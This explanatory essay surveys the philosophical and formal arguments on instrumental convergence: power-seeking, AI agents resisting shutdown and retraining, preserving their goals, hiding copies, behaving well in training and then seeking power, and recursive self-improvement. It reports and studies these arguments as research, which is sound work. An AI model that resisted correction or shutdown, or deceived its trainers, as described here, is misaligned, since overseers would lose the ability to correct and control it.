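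The third definition gives the weakest result, and one of Tarsney's examples shows why. Going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in the first and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the second. If outcomes 1 and 2 were swapped, the first lottery would match going up, and the second would be an extra option. But any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 should go up, and any agent with the opposite preference should go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. The extra option doesn't change this because it benefits only agents that would go down anyway.

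Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and then these definitions often fail to rank the positions. Tarsney proves that no better definition would solve the problem. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has two options:

- It can rule out any one outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely.
- It can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that it has a probability of 3/12 and the rest have 1/12 each.

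An agent that is easy to please, for which nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, should choose the first option. That option rules out the bad outcome and gives an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, for which one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0, should choose the second option, which gives 1/4 compared with 1/9 from the first. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind is more likely to be drawn, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of its goals. So no ranking of every possible position by power can predict what a random agent is more likely to do.

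The problem is less serious if one of the options is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can bring about anything the other options could lead to, so no option is better for any agent, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to behaviour if future agents will have a good chance of near-absolute power than if they will live among many others of similar strength. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people cannot get close to absolute power, and trying to get it is risky and rules out a quiet life.

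But even then, agents differ in how much they would risk. Absolute power is worth 1 to both agents in the example. The hard-to-please agent can otherwise expect only 1/4, so if failure were worth nothing to it, it would try to seize absolute power whenever its chance of success was above 25 percent. The easy-to-please agent can already get everything it wants by ruling out one outcome, so it has no reason to take any risk.

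Under Tarsney's definition, one agent's power need not reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes scarce when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would involve taking it from others.

### Gallow's biased agent

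In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, an agent's later options determine which actions it tends to take. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that choosing desires at random also has other effects, not all of which favour seeking power. He uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligent agent, Sia, would tend to do if her desires were chosen at random. Her tendencies include preserving her desires, as Bostrom predicted, and preferring choices that leave less to chance.

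A small example shows where the second tendency comes from. Suppose Sia can choose outcome W, outcome X, or a coin flip between Y and Z, and her utilities for the four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin flip is the best option about 29 percent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 percent, whereas without any bias each option would be best a third of the time. The coin flip is best less often because its value is the average of two draws, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single draw.

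Sia is also more likely to take an early action if it gives her more choices later, because more of her possible plans begin with it. This happens in the example with the doors, where each of the four rooms is equally likely to be best but three are behind the same door. An attempt to seize power could open up many later choices while leaving a lot to chance, so the two biases would pull in opposite directions. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea" which would be stronger in a particular case and that the question seemed difficult.

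Gallow does not count power among the goals he finds convergent. He warns, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, that it is easy to make power useful by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then everyone has a use for it. Tarsney accepts that his own results are mathematically elementary, but he thinks they matter because they imply that some agents will give up other things or take risks for power. Still, both think that random desires favour some choices over others, and neither thinks that this alone allows us to predict an attempt to take over the world.

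In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic question about what it means for power to be useful. Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. On another, the action must fit the goal in some way. The question doesn't arise in the models here because their agents maximise expected reward or utility by assumption, so an action is useful if it leads to a position from which the agent can expect more reward or utility.

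### Thorstad's objections

The gap between finding power useful and trying to take over the world is the subject of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
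- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The second claim does not follow from the first, because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim is stronger still. Most people want some money, few would do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Anyone who argues that AI systems will disempower humanity has to show that these systems would accept the resulting harm to people.

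The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may want power without wanting to destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. But Carlsmith's employee had the same scruples whether she stole or not, and a little concern for others may not hold an agent back when it has a lot to gain. Thorstad is right that the theorems do not establish how much an agent would care about people. But they do not assume that it would be indifferent to them either, since a reward function can include a large penalty for harming people, and the proof counts that function along with all its rearrangements.

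Thorstad thinks that Turner and colleagues establish something different from what the argument for catastrophe needs. If an agent was trying to disempower humanity, it would be useful to know that the agent would also resist shutdown, but this doesn't explain why it would try to disempower humanity. A preference for keeping options open doesn't explain this either, because, as Gallow argues, disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. An agent may also want more POWER only to better pursue a harmless goal, such as saving the whales.

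Thorstad next objects to the counting. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent could move freely around it but never leave, and in each state it would do something like count sheep. In the example with the doors, this would be like adding a third door with 96 harmless rooms behind it. The best of the 100 rooms would then be behind the third door in 96 percent of draws. The reasoning used to predict that most agents will avoid shutdown would now imply that most agents will go to Dreamland and stay there.

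If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. It seems more likely to be wrong, presumably because a sensible agent would not care which sheep it was counting. It would value all 96 rooms alike, so they would count as one outcome, and the third door would be best in only one draw in five. But then the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what an agent would do, and that applies to the shutdown result as well. One could reasonably reply that the futures open to a running agent differ in ways it might care about, whereas the states of Dreamland do not. But that assumes something about what agents are likely to care about, which the counting argument was supposed to avoid.

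Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by considering rearrangements of its goals. He imagines having to choose between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding more crimes to his options, such as blackmailing or murdering her, increases the share of rearrangements in which he would commit a crime. None of this makes him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and moral education, not from shuffling numbers. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a superintelligent system that has learned about morality from reasonably good training data.

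This objection is a good reason not to treat every rearrangement as a realistic possibility, but it is less reassuring about AI systems. Thorstad asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and he reports that it refused and gave good moral reasons. That shows it understood what was wrong with the plan, but a conversation about a hypothetical case is weak evidence of whether a system would act on such reasons when it had a strong incentive not to.

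### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with the point that what matters is whether power would help with the goals that future systems actually have, which will depend on human intentions, training data and the limits of the technology. Instrumental convergence could hold for most possible goals but for none of the goals that the systems people build will have. They make the same criticism of Gallow, because he also draws Sia's desires at random from everything she could want. Gallow agrees that this assumption is the place to object to his argument, but he asks what probabilities his critics would use instead.

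Turner and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accept that designers will try to choose a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That engineering claim may be true, but the theorem does not prove it.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is the most direct attempt at a mathematical answer, but their own example raises a doubt about it. If training left an agent's goals for new situations completely open, the CoinRun agent might have done anything when the coin moved. Instead, it quite predictably kept running to the end of the level. Bales and colleagues describe another system that learned to collect apples and avoid monsters. It picked up shields to protect itself, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters. Both systems ended up with the wrong goals, but those goals were close to what training had rewarded.

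Goals like these are far from random, so random goals may be a poor model of them, but they could still favour power. An agent that wants shields has as much reason to stay switched on as one that wants apples. To show that trained goals do favour power, one would have to examine the kinds of goals that training tends to produce and work out what each gives an agent reason to do. This is closer to Russell's method with the coffee robot than to Turner's with rearranged rewards.

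The theorems would still be useful for whatever training leaves undecided. Suppose, for illustration, that training gives 95 percent of systems a firm disposition to accept shutdown and leaves the matter open in the other 5 percent. If nine out of ten compatible goals in that 5 percent favour avoiding shutdown, as in Krakovna and Kramar's case with nine states, then 4.5 percent of all systems would avoid it. The theorems can provide the nine-in-ten figure, given their assumptions, but estimating the 5 percent would require evidence about training.

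*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also argues that training could make matters worse. It considers a system that already has a broad, misaligned goal and expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The system behaves well during training to avoid the penalties, so it earns high rewards, which strengthen the goal that led it to behave well. After training, when it notices that its situation has changed, it seeks power more openly. If this is right, good behaviour in training is not enough to show that the 5 percent is small. But the argument starts with a system that already has such a goal and understands that it is being trained, so it cannot be used to estimate how often training would produce such a system.

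Tarsney draws a modest conclusion from instrumental convergence. If most possible goals favour power, and intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals, developers about to release a system should not be extremely confident that it won't seek power. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or anything close to them, and he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train out unwanted tendencies. But even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power, he writes, would be "more than enough to worry about". He would most like to know how often such an agent would try to gain power when it was unlikely to succeed and failure would leave it much worse off. To calculate that, researchers would need a realistic account of how likely an agent is to have each goal and of what it would stand to lose by trying to gain power over humanity.

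## Control over its own survival and goals

In the antibiotic example, the drug company could interfere with its agent by switching it off, retraining it to work on something else, or requiring approval for every experiment. An agent with enough power over itself could prevent all of this, but it would need a different reason in each case. It would resist a shutdown if it expected to be able to advance its goal later. It would resist retraining if it cared what happened after its goal had changed. It would resist the approvals if it expected to choose better or faster than the people checking its work.

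### From "survival is useful" to "it will resist shutdown"

Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to preserve itself, like Russell's with the coffee robot, depends on the agent having a goal it can still serve later. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies his point about agents with several goals to shutdown, arguing that staying on may serve one goal and conflict with another. Suppose the agent values finding the antibiotic at 100, has a 30 percent chance of finding it, and values doing as the staff ask at 40. If they ask it to stop, resisting is worth 30 and stopping is worth 40, so it stops. We could not predict this just from knowing that survival is useful to the agent.

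Thorstad adds that anyone who fears a catastrophe needs the argument to hold when the agent will cause the catastrophe unless people stop it. A catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. An agent that wanted to cure patients would have little reason to stay switched on if that would kill them. To show that it would resist being switched off anyway, one would have to assume that it cares nothing for people or that something else matters more to it. This criticism is fair, but it covers only catastrophes that the agent foresees. An agent that wrongly expected its plan to go well would have no such reason to stop, even if the people who could switch it off saw the mistake.

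Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, formalizes the step from finding survival useful to resisting shutdown. In his model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make it more likely. Suppose carrying on is worth 30 to the agent, stopping is worth 0, and someone will press the button with probability 0.1 if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while preventing any press is worth 30, so the agent prevents it. If stopping were worth 40, the agent would press the button itself. It is indifferent among the three actions only if stopping and carrying on are worth the same.

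Thornley's proof needs six conditions. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad doesn't challenge the first five, and points out that some replies to Thornley reject the sixth. An agent that disliked tampering enough would leave the button alone.

Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has made a request. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An AI agent might similarly prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop when asked. That would be enough to let people stop it if they could always make the request. But a dog that obeys every command may learn to keep its distance when it has found something good, and an agent that obeyed every request to stop could likewise try to prevent people from making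 one. Designers would have to train agents not to ignore requests to stop and not to prevent them.

Gallow's agent Sia tends to keep her random desires, but Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that Gallow gives no better than even odds that she will make choices that help her survive. Clark replies that the incentive to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on what most random desires favour. If a goal takes time and requires the agent to keep running, an early shutdown makes success less likely. He concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. The argument also assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled. An agent that was unsure whether it had the right objective might prefer to let people stop it, since their decision would be evidence that it was making a mistake.

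### Agents that would accept shutdown

LeCun's point that the coffee robot has no reason to survive after delivering the coffee applies to other goals that end. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips before 2024. Once 2024 begins, nothing the agent does can further that goal, so it has no reason to keep running, although it might do so if it were unsure of the date. Until the deadline, it has the same kind of reason to avoid shutdown as any other agent.

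An agent also has less reason to survive if something else will do its work. Suppose the company plans to replace its agent with a newer model that has the same goal and a 50 percent chance of finding the antibiotic, up from 30 percent. The old agent should welcome the replacement, unless the new model will work on painkillers instead. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping its goal is in a sense more fundamental to an agent than surviving, at least for software that can copy itself or move between machines. Survival may seem more fundamental to people because it is usually one of our final goals.

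However, copies don't necessarily make an agent easier to stop. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a superintelligence would hide copies of itself so that its project would continue if people shut down the original. Such an agent might not resist being shut down.

Designers could try to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson describe a 2015 proposal by Soares and colleagues for an agent that has ordinary goals until someone presses the shutdown button and then wants only to shut down. The designers would balance the values of these goals so that, before the button is pressed, the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses it. In the example with the button, carrying on is worth 30, so stopping would have to be worth exactly 30 too. If a breakthrough raised the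 value of carrying on to 45, the value of stopping would also have to rise to 45, or the agent would try to stop people from pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson think training an agent with such precisely balanced preferences would be considerably harder than training one that simply wants to shut down.

They propose an AI whose *only* final goal is to shut down. To get work out of it, people would keep the shutdown button out of its reach and give it access in return for completing tasks. They might lock the button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack a cryptographic code. If the AI became good enough at hacking to open the safe, it would use that ability to shut itself down rather than against people. An agent that makes paperclips may go on securing its goal after reaching it, which an agent that has shut down can't do. The AI is also unlikely to believe by mistake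 that it has already shut down, since, as Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be certain that it exists.

An AI whose goal is to be shut down might behave badly to make people switch it off. For example, an image generator might produce disturbing pictures until its users shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to bad behavior with a slow shutdown, which would leave the AI running for a while with too little computing power to cause trouble. Doing its tasks would then be the better way to reach its goal. Training could also produce the wrong goal. An AI that learned to press a shutdown button might come to want to press the button rather than to shut down, and disconnect the button so that it could press it again. The proposal shows that an agent can have a goal without wanting to survive, but its usefulness depends on people keeping the button out of the AI's reach.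 Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI might shut down immediately, which would be safe but would leave the work undone.

Even this AI would want some power over itself. They note that it might resist people's attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

An agent judges a future change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose the company wants to retrain the antibiotic agent to develop painkillers, and the retrained agent would succeed 80 percent of the time. If success is worth 100 under the new goal, the retrained agent would have an expected utility of 80. But the present agent puts no value on painkillers, so under its current goal retraining is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 30. It therefore has a reason to refuse retraining, even though the change would leave it better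 satisfied.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip-making machine that considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The machine can understand the case for ecosystems, but it compares the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips, and that is nearly always the goal it already has.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports the same tendency in simple simulations. The simulated agent earns rewards for building petrol and electric cars, and can take an action that changes its reward for electric cars without reducing the number of cars it builds. The agent is indifferent to the change if petrol cars would still be the better choice afterward, but avoids the action if the change would make a material difference. It also has an incentive to stop anything else in the simulated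 world from corrupting the reward function.

Bostrom's argument applies only to final goals. An agent will readily drop an instrumental goal when it learns of a better method, as the antibiotic agent would stop asking for computers if it found that it needed microscopes. He also lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- *Social signalling.* Other agents may refuse to make a deal with an agent they can't trust. It could then benefit from adopting the honouring of its commitments as a final goal and letting them inspect it.
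- *Other people's preferences.* If the company offers twice the computing power to an agent that also cares about laboratory safety, the agent may find more antibiotics by coming to care about it.
- *Preferences about its own goals.* An agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate for compassion's sake.
- *Storage costs.* Suppose part of an agent's utility function costs 1 to store and process, and has a one in a thousand chance of ever affecting a decision worth 100. Its expected benefit is 0.1, so the agent does better to delete it.

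In each case the agent still decides by its present goals, which favour a change. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* adds a case in which a more intelligent machine reads the paperclip maker's source code and orders it to change its goal. If the paperclip maker would be destroyed for refusing, and obeying would leave some paperclips in the world, obeying could serve its present goal better. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) similarly notes that being rational may not be useful to an agent if others treat it worse because they know it is rational, or if its final goal is partly to be irrational.

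People change their goals more freely. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want experiences that involve that change. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

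### Judging the future by present or future utility

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it predicts and evaluates its own future. At every step in their model, the agent chooses both an action and its next utility function. One example is a chess program that earns rewards between 0 and 1 for playing legal moves and winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a value of 1.

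Suppose the program earns an average of 0.5 per step now, but would play carelessly after the change and earn 0.1. With γ at 0.9, as in the earlier examples, a constant reward per step is worth ten times its amount in total. The program's choice depends on which kind of agent it is.

| Kind of agent | How it evaluates its future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
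| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will still play as it does now | 5 | 5 | Doesn't care either way |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how the change would affect its play | 5 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent has no reason to play well once it has made the change. It might not care whether people switched it off, but at worst it would care only about continuing to run and might be hard to stop. The ignorant agent could damage its own circuits because it doesn't realise this would affect its later decisions. Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, such as rewriting its program to run faster while choosing equally good moves.

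The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also leaves open whether the agent would tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened. The way the realistic agent evaluates the future keeps it from wrecking a good goal, but it has a serious drawback, because it also gives the agent a reason to protect a bad one. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it would want to stop learning.

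Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent can abandon a goal without failing at instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. A critic in an online discussion of the paper simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, so on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops painting. She never neglects the goal while she has it.

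The critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. This seems right if she wants a finished wall. If she only wants to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time, giving one up does her no harm. But then she would do even better to adopt a goal she couldn't fail to achieve, like the hedonistic chess program. Southan accepts that AI systems may keep their goals for other reasons, and claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. To predict what a real system would do, one would have to know how its training had led it to evaluate the future.

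### What an AI would count as itself

A language model is stored as a file of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and thousands of copies can run from the same file at once. A system that wanted to preserve "itself" could therefore want to protect the file, for example, or to keep one particular copy running.

| What it counts as itself | What would end it | What it could accept |
|---|---|---|
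| This running copy | The end of its task or conversation | Changes to the stored file that don't affect this copy |
| The weights | Deletion of every copy of the file, and perhaps retraining | The end of any running copy |
| A lineage of models | The end of the series without a successor | Retirement in favour of a newer version |
| Its goal | Any change that leaves nothing pursuing the goal | Deletion, if another system takes over the work |

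An agent that valued survival only as a means wouldn't have to decide which of these it was. It would want to preserve whatever was most likely to find the antibiotic. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities. He suggests that it may be more useful to tell such agents apart by their final goals, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories. On this view, survival largely means that the goal continues.

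But copies with the same weights can have different goals. If the company told one copy to find an antibiotic and another to cut the laboratory's costs, the first might have more in common with a rival company's antibiotic agent than with the other copy. Copies could also compete if their goals referred to themselves. For example, an agent that wanted to be the one to discover the antibiotic could not leave the work to a copy, as it could if it only wanted the antibiotic to be discovered.

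An agent's idea of what counts as itself matters more if its survival, or its end, is a final goal. Goldstein and Robinson worry that a shutdown-seeking AI might identify with all its copies and similar systems, and try to destroy the world to make sure they had all stopped. It might instead believe that it ceases to exist whenever it changes, in which case almost anything would count as success. Its designers would have to get its idea of itself right as well as its goal.

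### Autonomy and freedom from control

An agent could also want to control its own conduct while it is running, because getting approval takes time and the people in charge may refuse. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, because it would want its plans to work reliably. The prediction assumes that the superintelligence's judgment is more reliable than theirs. An agent that botched one experiment in ten, and knew that the staff caught most of its errors, would have reason to want their checks.

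Philosophers often use *autonomy* to mean acting on principles one endorses, rather than freedom from such checks. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) draws on Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting for the sake of duty. A laboratory assistant who reports failed experiments only because her supervisor reads the records acts in accordance with duty. If she reports them because she thinks hiding them would be wrong, she acts for the sake of duty.

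Mossakowski and Grass think that current language models only follow norms, without understanding them well enough to produce similar ones. A *subject*, in their sense, could develop and internalise its own norms. Producing norms seems a weak test, since a chatbot can write a code of conduct on request. Better evidence would be a system that kept to a norm when nobody was checking, even though breaking it would have helped with its task.

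An agent can be autonomous in this sense and still be under outside control. The honest assistant still acts on her own principles when her supervisor reads the records, and she may approve of the checks because she knows she makes mistakes. A machine that nobody could switch off or retrain would be free from control, but it would not be autonomous if it had never asked whether its goal was worth pursuing. Protecting its goal could even prevent it from becoming autonomous. The paperclip maker can reflect on its goal, but it rejects any change that would mean fewer paperclips. An autonomous mind would have to be able to conclude that its goal was a mistake. It might accept a correction or a shutdown because it agreed with the reasons, but it might also refuse one it thought was wrong.

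## Whether it would want to improve itself

An agent that refused to let the drug company retrain it might still want to retrain itself. Omohundro and Bostrom both expected intelligent machines to seek more capability, because it would help with almost any goal. But an upgrade might also change what the agent wants.

### Why more capability is useful, and when it isn't

Omohundro thought improvements to an agent's own software were unusually valuable because they last. Getting one more experiment right gives the antibiotic agent one result, but learning to design experiments better helps with every experiment it runs afterwards. The argument in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is equally general, because a smarter agent will probably do better at whatever it is trying to do.

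Omohundro also thought designers could not prevent self-improvement. An agent locked out of its own code could write a second program to do the improved thinking. An agent given a revulsion against changing its code could build a new layer on top and change that freely. These examples show that forbidding one method leaves others open. But they don't show that an agent that disliked becoming more capable by any method would try to get around that dislike, since succeeding would bring about what it disliked.

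According to Bostrom, the incentive to improve itself is strongest for an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence and so gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Other agents may have better uses for their time, because intelligence takes resources to acquire and run. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock. It then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

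Suppose finding the antibiotic is worth 1 to the agent. An upgrade would raise its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 but use up time and computing power worth 0.1. If the agent is sure that its goal will survive, upgrading is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.4 for staying as it is, so it upgrades. An agent with the easier goal of keeping the laboratory's records, which already succeeds 95 percent of the time, wouldn't upgrade, because it would gain at most 0.05 and use up 0.1.

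The agent also wouldn't upgrade if something other than intelligence was holding it back. If the main obstacle were slow-growing bacterial cultures, which more intelligence can't speed up, an upgrade might raise the chance of success only to 0.45, too little to justify its cost. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who similarly write that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Even the large gain wouldn't be worth it if the upgrade cost more than 0.4, perhaps because retraining would use up most of the agent's budget.

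### Salib's objection

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People worry that a system more capable than they are might have different goals and push them aside. An AI considering building a more capable AI should have the same worry.

Omohundro had already warned that a modification that subtly changed an agent's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its future. He therefore expected agents to study themselves closely and state their goals clearly before they changed anything. A chess robot with a utility function written in its program could plausibly do this, but Salib has in mind systems trained by machine learning, whose goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Such a system might not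 know its own goals well enough to copy them.

It could try to train its successor on the same rewards, but he thinks this would not be enough. For example, a machine might be rewarded in training whenever it made a paperclip. If it always made them by bending metal, it could come to value bending metal into that shape. If it then trained a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor could discover that casting paperclips is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would be an improvement by the standard of the people who designed the rewards but a failure by the first machine's standard, and the two would compete for metal.

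Trained systems do pick up wrong goals like this, as the CoinRun agent did. Salib cites another agent that was rewarded for opening chests but learned to collect every key, even when it had more keys than it could use.

The argument applies whether the agent builds a separate successor or alters itself. In both cases, Salib's agent judges the result by its present goals, as the "realistic" chess program did. Unlike that program, however, it has to guess what each modification would do.

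### When the risk is worth taking

Suppose again that the agent has a 0.4 chance of finding the antibiotic now and would have a 0.8 chance after an upgrade that kept its goal. An upgraded version with a different goal would be worth nothing to it. Ignore the cost of upgrading for the moment, and let *k* be the probability that the upgrade keeps the goal. The agent upgrades only if

0.8 × *k* > 0.4, that is, if *k* > 0.5.

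In general, *k* must be greater than the agent's chance of success without the upgrade divided by its chance with a faithful one. If making the upgrade also lowered the second chance by 0.1, to 0.8, *k* would have to be above 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Changing the other figures makes a larger difference.

| Situation | Chance of success without upgrading | Chance after an upgrade that keeps the goal | Upgrades if *k* is above |
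|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| The upgrade helps only a little | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| The goal is already easy | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| A rival has upgraded | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| The company will probably replace the agent unless it improves | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

In the fourth case, a rival agent wants the same laboratory equipment for another purpose. Once the rival has upgraded, the antibiotic agent is less likely to succeed whatever it does, but it loses more by staying as it is. In the last case, there is a three in four chance that the company will replace the agent with a model that works on painkillers, so staying as it is gives it only a 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 chance of success. It should accept an upgrade that would probably change its goal, because the goal will probably be lost otherwise.

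The threat of replacement has this effect only if upgrading would remove the threat. If the company were just as likely to replace the upgraded version, both options would be worth a quarter as much, so the agent would still need *k* to be above 0.5.

The results also depend on how bad a changed goal would be. If a version with an altered goal would still do some useful work on antibiotics, worth 0.2 to the present agent, *k* would only have to be above (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.33. But an altered goal could also make the agent work against its original one. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books but wants to burn them after a bad modification. If the present agent valued such an outcome at −0.2, *k* would have to be above 0.6.

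Having a rival does not always make it worthwhile to start *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Conitzer uses game theory to consider two companies or countries deciding whether to start. Suppose starting is worth 1 to whoever does it but causes expected damage of 1.5 to each party. If the other party holds back, starting is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better.

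If the other party starts, the best choice depends on how the dangers combine. If such projects either always end in disaster or never do, a second one adds no danger. A party then faces the damage of 1.5 whether or not it joins in, so joining in is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and holding back is worth −1.5. Each party will start if it expects the other to, although both would be better off if neither did. But if the second project doubles the danger, joining in is worth 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the −1.5 from holding back.

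Two AI agents could each face the choice of whether to upgrade. The danger Salib describes is mostly one that each agent would create for itself by upgrading. A rival's upgrade doesn't make the antibiotic agent's own upgrade any safer for its goal, so the agent still has to weigh that risk against what it would lose by falling behind. If each agent instead feared a runaway successor that would destroy everything no matter who built it, a rival's decision to upgrade could make caution pointless.

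Salib thinks AI systems might avoid such races more easily than people do. At first only a few systems would be able to improve themselves, and they might reveal their plans by showing one another their code. He acknowledges that reading intentions from code may be very hard. An agent would need a similar skill to check a successor's goals, so agents that could make agreements not to race might have less reason to want them.

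### Solving the problem or avoiding it

Salib accepts that an agent could upgrade safely once it had learned to give its successors its own goals. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which an agent becomes able to see the danger, improve itself, and align its successors. He expects the abilities to appear in that order because he thinks each requires most of what the one before it does. To see the danger, an agent must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must understand this and also do machine learning research at the highest level. Aligning its successors is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones.

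He draws the same conclusion from what people can do. Most can follow the argument about AI risk, a few can build better AI, and none has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems could decide, and that people would have a chance to solve alignment first.

Salib's argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI agent that saw the danger would stop. Many of the people improving AI understand the risk and carry on. Salib attributes this partly to an arms race, but as the table shows, competition would push AI agents the same way. If cautious agents paused, self-improvement would be left to agents that didn't see the danger or didn't care whether their goals survived. And an agent that did learn to align its successors would align them with its own goals, so if it wanted only paperclips, its success would put people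 in more danger.

An agent could also improve itself in small steps. If each of ten upgrades independently had a 0.95 chance of preserving the agent's goal, the chance that all ten would preserve it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With a 0.9 chance for each upgrade, the probability would fall to about 0.35. Small steps therefore help only if each is very reliable or if the agent can find and undo its mistakes.

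When a system improves itself, one bad update can pass to its successors and outlast the conditions that caused it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that could rewrite both a working agent and its own method of improving that agent. The researchers gave it tasks that led it to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The experiment involved a faulty instruction, not a new final goal.

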